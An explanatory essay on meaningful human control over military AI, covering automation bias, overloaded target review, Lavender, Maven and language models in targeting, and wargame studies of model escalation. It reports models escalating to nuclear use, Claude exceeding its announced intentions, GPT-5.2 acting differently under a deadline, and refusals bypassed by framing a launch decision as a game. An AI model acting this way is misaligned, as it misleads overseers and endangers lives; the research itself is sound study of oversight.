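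Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Their second premise is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude this second case. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* summarises what Roff and Moyes think would help: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the ability to intervene in time, and human accountability.

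*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. It adapts them from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Under that theory, for example, someone with a severe phobia is not responsible for acting on it, because the phobia makes him act the same way however good his reasons for acting differently.

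Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system includes the weapon, its operators and their screens. The test is what would happen if the facts were different. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and the attack would have to stop if the commander regarded their presence as a reason to stop. A system that spares the children only because it happened to choose another target fails the test.

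Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. He need not be in control at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver can't control his car when it crashes, but his responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how tracing can fail without any bad intentions. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts the responsibility but thinks the weapon is better than it is. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so tracing fails.

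On this account, a person in the loop is neither enough for control nor always necessary. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro wants a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance but doubt that procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, whose list of what a general would have to assess before a launch includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

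Meaningful human control also doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon can't spare civilians, and uses it for that reason, may satisfy both conditions. The attack is then a deliberate crime for which the commander is clearly responsible.

### Is the phrase too vague to test?

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people often don't specify what humans are supposed to control, which could be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A captain who can switch Phalanx on and off controls the weapon, but may not have time to control an individual attack. Article 36 itself, in *Evaluating human control*, treats "meaningful human control" as a "placeholder". E-International Relations adds that nobody has established how the proposed elements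 fit together, or how much reliability is enough. Tracking has the same problem, because people can disagree about which moral reasons are relevant and how dependably a system must respond to them.

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) that people debating human control focus too narrowly on the weapon and its operator at the moment of use, and assume that people control today's weapons. A pilot who releases a bomb on coordinates that other officers chose may know very little about the target. If his control counts as meaningful, an autonomous weapon might meet the same standard, and if it doesn't, people already lacked meaningful control over some strikes before autonomous weapons existed.

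Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that meaningful human control is achievable once AI selects the options. She argues that the system's speed and screens shape what operators notice and which actions they consider, so it is more than a tool they use. This is plausible, but she supports it mainly with philosophy and descriptions of military programmes, not with measurements of how operators behave.

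Vagueness is a serious defect in a legal rule on human control, because two states could accept the same words and run their targeting very differently. But parts of human control can be measured. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail at any of the three steps. They also point out that people can lose control without a machine gaining it. A tester could measure how long a supervisor takes to make each decision, what share of errors the supervisor catches, and how often an order to abort arrives in time.

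### Too little time

A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second reaches a ship one minute after the ship's radar detects it at 60 kilometres. If the interceptor has to launch while the missile is still 20 kilometres away, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. If the radar takes ten seconds to identify the missile, 30 are left. The crew has even less time for each missile when several arrive at once. E-International Relations cites a report that Russia's S-400 air-defence system can engage more than 36 targets simultaneously. An operator who divided one minute equally among 36 engagements would have less than two seconds for each.

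In attacks on ground targets, the shortage of time is more often a choice. Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme that was supposed to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The software lists "objects of interest" and the operator picks one. The Army stresses that the machine can't fire the weapon. Faster detection could give the crew more time to think if the Army kept the total time the same. But if a crew that used to need 30 seconds now has to fire within ten, the time for human judgement has to shrink too.

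### Too many cases

Suppose that software proposes 30 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, so one supervisor can check only 12 of them. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong and a check catches 70 per cent of errors. On average, 1.2 of the three wrong proposals are among the 12 he checks, so he catches 0.84 an hour. If he approves the other 18 without a check, 2.16 wrong proposals pass every hour, which is 7.2 per cent of all proposals.

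In general, if e is the share of proposals that are wrong, f the share that someone checks, and c the share of errors that a check catches, the share of all proposals that are wrong and still pass is

e(1 − f × c)

Here that is 0.10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.072. The formula assumes that the supervisor picks the 12 cases at random. The next table keeps the same supervisor and changes only the number of proposals.

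| Proposals per hour | Share checked | Wrong proposals that pass per hour | As a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 0.36 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 40% | 2.16 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 20% | 5.16 | 8.6% |
| 180 | 6.7% | 17.16 | 9.5% |

The supervisor works equally hard in every row and always catches 0.84 errors an hour. At 180 proposals an hour, he hardly changes the result, although every strike has his approval.

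The supervisor could instead spend two minutes on each of the 30 proposals. This would catch more errors than 12 thorough checks if the quick look caught more than 28 per cent of errors. He could also start with the proposals with the lowest confidence scores, but this helps only if the errors have low scores. The mistakes of the Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence would have come near the end of his list.

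How the supervisor handles the unchecked proposals makes a bigger difference. If the supervisor rejects all 18, only 0.36 wrong proposals pass per hour instead of 2.16. But the force also gives up about 16 correct targets an hour, which a commander may not accept during a battle. With two more supervisors, the force could check all 30 proposals and reduce the errors to 0.9 an hour without giving up any targets. The calculation is the same whether a recognition model, a database or a language model produces the proposals.

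### Automation bias

The 70 per cent catch rate assumes that the supervisor forms an independent view. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. If this bias reduced the catch rate to 20 per cent, 9.2 per cent of all proposals would be wrong and still pass, even with 12 proper five-minute checks an hour.

Psychologists first studied this bias mainly in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event that both groups could see on their instruments, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students who had no computer.

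*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment, which tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aeroplane were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser either had extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

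Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People with perfect practice scores changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got every practice round wrong.

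These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not rates of automation bias. The task was also so hard that participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice. The curve is uncertain for people with the most AI background, because there were few of them. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The experiment does show that reliance on a machine varies with the user, so an army can't assume that a short introduction to AI will make its operators more sceptical, when it may make them less so.

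In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published a test of how a robot's advice affects decisions to kill. More than 500 volunteers briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, identified one from memory as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteers had been warned that it could be wrong, yet they reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The volunteers were not soldiers, and because the pictures disappeared quickly, they could not look again to check the robot's advice.

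Experts can also be misled, though less easily. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Unlike Holbrook's volunteers, the radiologists could see the image the whole time. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got about 20 per cent right and the very experienced ones about 46 per cent.

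### Opaque outputs and lost skill

A supervisor can sometimes correct an opaque system without understanding it. In Wood and Rebera's example, the software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the video is enough to reveal the mistake. A mistake is much harder to catch if the software found the target in a pattern of telephone records. E-International Relations argues that operators often have no other information they could use to contest such an output, which leaves them without grounds to use their veto.

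Operators can learn from experience where a system tends to fail, but this knowledge goes out of date. Wood and Rebera note that engineers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An operator who has learned that the old version confuses tractors with tanks can't assume that the new one still does.

Operators may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the difficult cases but takes over the routine work through which they practised. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this from four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from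 28.4 per cent before the change to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods of a few months and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the drop. An intelligence analyst who mostly approves a machine's labels would similarly get little practice in finding targets without it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervisors can lose the decision even when a system uses no machine learning. In 2003, the American air-defence system Patriot classified aircraft and missiles by rules that engineers had written. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

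The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, published in 2004, the criteria for that class were too broad, and the equipment that identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited contact with other units that might have corrected the error. The inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

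A person in the battery had to authorise the launch, so a human was in the loop. E-International Relations argues that the crew lacked the information to judge when to doubt the system. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Both accounts are consistent with the inquiry's findings. The crew could have refused to fire, but their training, the time pressure and the information on their screen all made firing more likely.

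The sky was also full of friendly aircraft. According to a 2005 US Defense Science Board report, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Because real targets were so rare, the crews would have needed to be more suspicious of alarms than their training had made them.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. The report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these officers, the military approved Lavender for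 wide use after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal conditions. Records of when analysts opened and approved each case could settle the dispute over how carefully they check the results, but the military has not published them.

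If the officers' account is accurate, the check could not have worked as a general safeguard. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 180 targets an hour. Checking the target's sex catches a mistake only when the machine has marked a man and the intelligence points to a woman, so it would miss a wrongly marked male police officer or a man with the same name as a fighter. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrong names among 37,000, although the officers did not claim that the military attacked everyone on the list.

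Checking each of 37,000 people for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours. Checking each for five minutes would take about 3,080 hours, or one 40-hour week for 77 analysts. Five minutes would hardly be enough to decide whether someone may be killed, but a large army could staff much longer checks than the ones the officers described, so a shortage of staff alone would not explain why those checks were so short.

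### When the link fails

A supervisor can't stop a weapon that no longer receives his signals. Jamming is especially effective near the target, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from an enemy jammer that transmits with the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times more strongly than the pilot's. At 500 metres from the jammer, it is about 400 times stronger. The pilot therefore tends to lose the link during the final approach, when the camera is close enough to show clearly what he is about to hit.

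The designer has to decide in advance what a drone does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. It can break off, circle until the link returns, or continue. If jamming cuts the link in 60 of 100 attacks, drones that always break off complete at most 40, while drones that continue might complete all of them. An army that is losing most of its drones to jamming has an obvious reason to choose drones that continue. This is how target lock spread in Ukraine, and with target lock a person still picks the target. But once a drone can fly without a link, letting software pick the target too requires no new radio or airframe, so it is a comparatively small step.

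Even with target lock, a pilot's proper decision to strike can become outdated during the dive, because the situation may change after the pilot approves it. Suppose that someone walks into the danger area once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that this happens is about 2 per cent during a final approach of 14 seconds without a link, and about 11 per cent during one of 72 seconds, which is what a lock at 2,000 metres allows.

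Designers can keep the link despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't affect, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, and it is impractical for a large swarm. Designers can also limit how long and how far a drone may fly without contact. These limits reduce the number of successful attacks, so the pressure to relax them grows as the enemy's jamming improves.

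### Can interfaces and training preserve judgement?

Defenders of these systems reply that the failures come from bad design and poor training, which armies can correct. Wood and Rebera argue that soldiers with good character, practised judgement and a basic knowledge of what a system can do may use it responsibly even if they can't see inside it. They also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. A commander who accepts this would limit how many decisions one person makes in a shift and choose that person carefully. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test it on operators.

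Some experiments support parts of this. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who had done badly in the practice rounds made better use of AI advice if they had more background in AI. When they changed an answer, those with the least background were right about half the time, and those with the most were right nearly 70 per cent of the time. But the researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways.

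Training that includes failures has stronger support. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told it could fail, though still not completely. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the tracing condition, which requires someone who knows that others may hold them responsible.

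Explaining the machine's reasons seems to help less than one might expect. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people on decisions about the nutrients in meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, while others first had to take an extra step, such as giving their own answer or waiting for the suggestion. The extra steps reduced blind agreement more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. They are not a complete remedy, because Holbrook's volunteers also gave their own answer first and then changed it when a robot's random advice contradicted it.

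None of these experiments tested trained soldiers under fire, and all of them involved far fewer decisions than a targeting cell makes in a war. The results give reason to think that training and design can raise the catch rate, but not that they can raise it enough at 180 proposals an hour.

An army could measure how often its supervisors catch bad targeting proposals. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording how often the screeners notice them. A targeting cell could insert proposals that it knows to be wrong, block any strike on them, and count how many its supervisors approve. If they approved nine out of ten, their commander would know that human review caught almost no errors, and could slow the flow of proposals or add people until the result improved. This would also answer part of the complaint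 that meaningful human control is too vague to test. The commander would have to accept fewer strikes whenever supervisors approved too many of the wrong proposals.

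## Language models in targeting and crisis decisions

A supervisor with 20 seconds to review each target reads whatever the software displays. A recognition model displays an image with a box around a detected object and a score, while a language model writes a paragraph that may give convincing reasons for a strike but omit the one report containing evidence against it.

Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They usually then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, to make the kinds of answer people rate highly more likely. Both stages favour text that reads well. These models are useful because accurate text often reads well too, but a sentence about a rocket store that closed a year ago can read just like one about a store in use today.

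### What a language model adds

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s. The early ones relied on hand-built decision trees, and learned models now find objects in images and patterns in signals. Language models do similar work on text, and their makers advertise them for writing briefings, drafting reports and explaining situations. The American company Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask questions about their data in plain English.

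A language model can also rank options. An officer might give it 200 sites and ask which matter most to the enemy's air defence. In the interceptor example, a formula set how much each death counted. Here the officer gives no formula for how much a site matters, so the model's training determines how it weighs a radar against a fuel depot.

Engineers can also connect the model to other software. The model writes a command in a fixed format, such as a search for all images of a site since May. An ordinary program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input before the model writes its next command. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. Several agents can pass text to one another. One might search, another rank the results and a third draft an order, possibly with nobody reading the text in between.

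### How one sentence can settle a strike

Suppose an army holds 60 reports about a warehouse at the edge of a town. In March an informant said that a militia "may be" storing rockets there. In May a drone filmed lorries outside. In July an aid agency announced that it was storing food there. An officer asks the system to find rocket stores in the district.

1. The search program picks the ten reports that best match the question. The aid agency's notice does not mention rockets, so it is not among them.
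2. The model summarises the ten reports as "militia rocket store, with lorry traffic consistent with use". The informant's "may be" has disappeared.
3. A ranking agent reads the summary, not the reports, and puts the warehouse fourth out of 200 sites.
4. A drafting agent proposes a bomb and writes a legal justification, which describes the building as a military objective because it holds rockets.
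5. The officer sees the summary, the rank and the justification, which all agree.

The officer can still refuse, and can open the ten reports if there is time, but the screen doesn't show that the July notice exists. The officer's approval comes after the decisive step, in which the system labelled a food store as a rocket store before any human had looked at the evidence.

The agreement between the three texts is also misleading. The odds that the warehouse holds rockets, after a piece of evidence, are

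new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if there are rockets / probability of it if there are none)

If one in five such warehouses holds rockets, the initial odds are 1 to 4. If the informant's report is four times as likely when there are rockets, it raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. This calculation ignores the lorries because they would visit a food store too. An officer who treats the summary, the rank and the justification as three independent confirmations multiplies the initial odds by four three times and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. That is above a firing threshold of 0.9, though all three texts come from the same informant. If the aid agency's notice is ten times as likely when there are no rockets, counting the informant's report once and including the notice would have given a probability of about 9 per cent.

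A recognition model returns a confidence score that testers can compare with how often it is correct. When a language model writes "high confidence" in a summary, it generates those words in the same way as the rest of the sentence and gives testers no comparable number. Engineers can reduce the problem by making the system attach a source and date to every claim and search separately for contrary evidence, though someone then has to read what it finds.

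### Maven and the war against Iran

The best-known targeting system that includes a language model is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon under a $1.3 billion contract. It shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike.

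The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Post, as cited by Military Times, the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many teams can work at once and staff may have prepared targets long before the war. The Pentagon has not published records of how long each review took or how often an officer rejected a proposal. Press descriptions of what the software can do also call for some caution, since Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

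The Pentagon says that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV quotes this statement and says the military used Anthropic's tools in the Iran operations. These claims are compatible, but a model can influence targeting even when humans approve every strike. For example, if a model ranks 1,000 sites and officers review only the first 300 that day, the ranking determines which sites they consider.

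On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised it would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Bloomberg's report on the announcement also revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The new doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and future practice as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, considers the technology too unreliable for that step.

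The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tool they use. But a commander who monitors a network of agents faces the same problem as the overloaded supervisor, made harder because each proposal comes with a well-written argument in its favour.

### The school at Minab

The strike on the school at Minab came on the first day of the war, and most of the dead were children. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. No published official investigation has established that AI played any part in the strike.

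CNN's sources said that US Central Command had created the coordinates for the attack from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which fits the view of former military officials that people were to blame, not AI. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called this reckless and the attack a war crime. In the findings reported there, the mission criticized the failure to check and update intelligence and did not assign a role to AI.

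Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. This counts against the early explanation by Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge, who thought the main problem was the school's proximity to a military site. The US State Department rejected the mission's report.

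Only Bloomberg has reported that AI contributed to the strike. It said Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI all played a part. The Pentagon has not released the investigators' report, so this finding is unconfirmed. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who says the investigation is continuing, although other officials said it had been all but complete for months.

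Bloomberg's account and that of the former officials could both be true. Some people may have failed to update a record, and others may have trusted software that repeated it. Wood and colleagues would object to the question "was it AI?", because they argue that criticisms of one type of system often do not apply to another. For Minab, investigators would have to establish separately whether a recognition model had labelled the building, whether a language model had ranked it or drafted its legal justification, and which records an officer opened before approving the strike. If the recognition model was at fault, it would need better training images, but improving it would not prevent an error by the language model.

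### Early wargames with language models

In a wargame, players make the decisions of governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Researchers have used language models as players to see what the models would recommend.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the first widely cited experiment of this kind in 2024, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented nations for 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times, and scored each action by severity, with a nuclear attack scoring by far the highest. All five models showed some escalation, including arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings, and a company would be unlikely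 to sell that version to an army without further training.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate such teams. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Lamparth and colleagues' own account is milder, because they also found considerable general agreement between people and models, with differences in particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so these models were poor stand-ins for an actual team.

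### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play whole crises against each other. In each game, two players led opposing invented nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a value that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war had a value of 100, a single tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory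 in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. Actions in the nuclear range also had a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps without the other side knowing that this was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
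| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

The first three rows give shares of the 14 times each model played, counting both sides when it played itself. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions worth 725 and 950. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action a model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened in 45 of about 650 choices.

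Threats seldom worked. When one model took an action in the nuclear range, its rival de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Models also could not rely on their rivals' announcements, because in the middle range of the ladder 70 per cent of Claude's actions went beyond what it had announced.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between the two kinds of game. It reached 450 in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, so a tester who tried only the games without a deadline would have judged the model safe. If each appearance were independent and the kind of game made no difference, a split this lopsided in that direction would occur about three times in 1,000. Payne suggests that later training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained except when waiting means certain defeat, though he acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

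### Problems with the scoring and the prompts

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. He appears to count every action worth 450 or more, but two of those, worth 850 and 950, are threats rather than strikes, so a game could be counted without any nuclear explosion. He mentions that a strategic threat came before any nuclear use three times, so the true share may be lower, though it is probably still high.

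The scoring also favoured escalation. A side that made a concession always lost territory if its rival made none. A threat against cities counted as 350 points until one side had taken an action in the tactical nuclear range, and as 850 afterwards. Its lead over all-out conventional war, which counted as 100, therefore grew from 250 points to 750. Payne intended this rule to preserve the importance of the nuclear threshold, but it also rewarded crossing it. The models saw only verbal descriptions, and Payne did not train them on the game, so they could learn its incentives only by watching the territory change. The scoring therefore probably explains who won better than why the models escalated.

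The instructions matter more. All three cases of all-out nuclear war came from two scenarios. In one, the player was told that "success requires decisive nuclear action" and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In the other, the player's regime faced destruction and the player was told to consider all options. A model that escalates in these scenarios may be following its instructions. But the instructions don't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 also reached between 450 and 725 in a 15-turn contest over mining rights, whose text did not mention nuclear weapons.

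Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Playing the same scenario with and without the deadline would address the first problem. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

A newer experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), varies only the language in which the prompt is written. In its scenario, two invented nations compete for a resource called "oranium", and only one of them has nuclear weapons. The researchers gave nine models the same history of nine rounds and asked for a tenth move, from 0 for doing nothing to 10 for a nuclear launch. In the title, they suggest asking in Japanese to avoid a nuclear recommendation. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly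 whether to launch, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was presented as part of an academic game.

A model's refusal is weak protection if a planner can remove it by calling the crisis an exercise. The moves a model makes when told it is playing a game may also differ from the advice it would give in a real crisis. An army would therefore have to test the prompts it plans to use, and test them again whenever somebody rewrites them.

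### People in comparable games

The political scientist Reid Pauly found that senior Americans in wargames between 1958 and 1972 were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though their lives were not at risk. They may have imagined the consequences, or worried about what colleagues would think of them. Their reluctance counts against the common argument that wargame results can be dismissed because nobody dies. Payne suggests that models lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, though he also points out that 80 years without nuclear use is a short record and may be partly due to luck.

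People are not always so careful, and scenarios and instructions also push them towards escalation. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, limited nuclear strikes led to an exchange that would have killed half a billion people, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack on an Iranian city to save the lives of US soldiers.

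No human teams played Payne's game, so we cannot conclude from his figures that models are more dangerous than people. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is more useful here, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024. A fair comparison today would give officers the same scenario, scoring and deadline as current models, and have other officers play with a model as their adviser.

### From playing a leader to advising one

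The language models in Payne's experiments chose every action themselves, but he writes that nobody proposes giving language models control of nuclear decisions. A president can reject a model's reckless recommendation, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about the chance of a nuclear launch.

The games are more relevant to forecasting, which governments do want from an adviser. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the rival's action 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2's 59 per cent. But some of the errors came at critical moments. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. A leader who had read that forecast might have seen no reason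 to offer a compromise.

An adviser also influences a decision through what it leaves out. If it presents three courses of action and all of them are attacks, a leader who picks the mildest has decided only which attack to make. Wood and colleagues note that framing options this way can undermine careful judgement. Automation bias, familiar from simpler systems, would add to the effect.

### Could a model slow a crisis down?

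The same ability could give leaders more options to consider. In October 1962 President Kennedy and many of his advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and they settled on a naval blockade only after several days of discussion. Within minutes, a model could suggest a blockade, a private message and a proposal for mutual withdrawal, and make a case for each. It could also describe how a defensive move might look to the other side. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and then chose to de-escalate.

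Models can also show restraint throughout a crisis. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about the loyalty of allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing. In the same scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. But GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, so a government that chose its adviser by results in such games would choose a more aggressive model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, which makes it a better basis for choosing an adviser whose job includes finding ways to avoid a crisis.

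Planners could also use the models before a crisis, when they have time to read and argue. Payne proposes running thousands of games to look for weaknesses in deterrence or in how governments communicate. This seems sensible if planners investigate unexpected results rather than accept them, because a flaw shared by the models would appear in every game.

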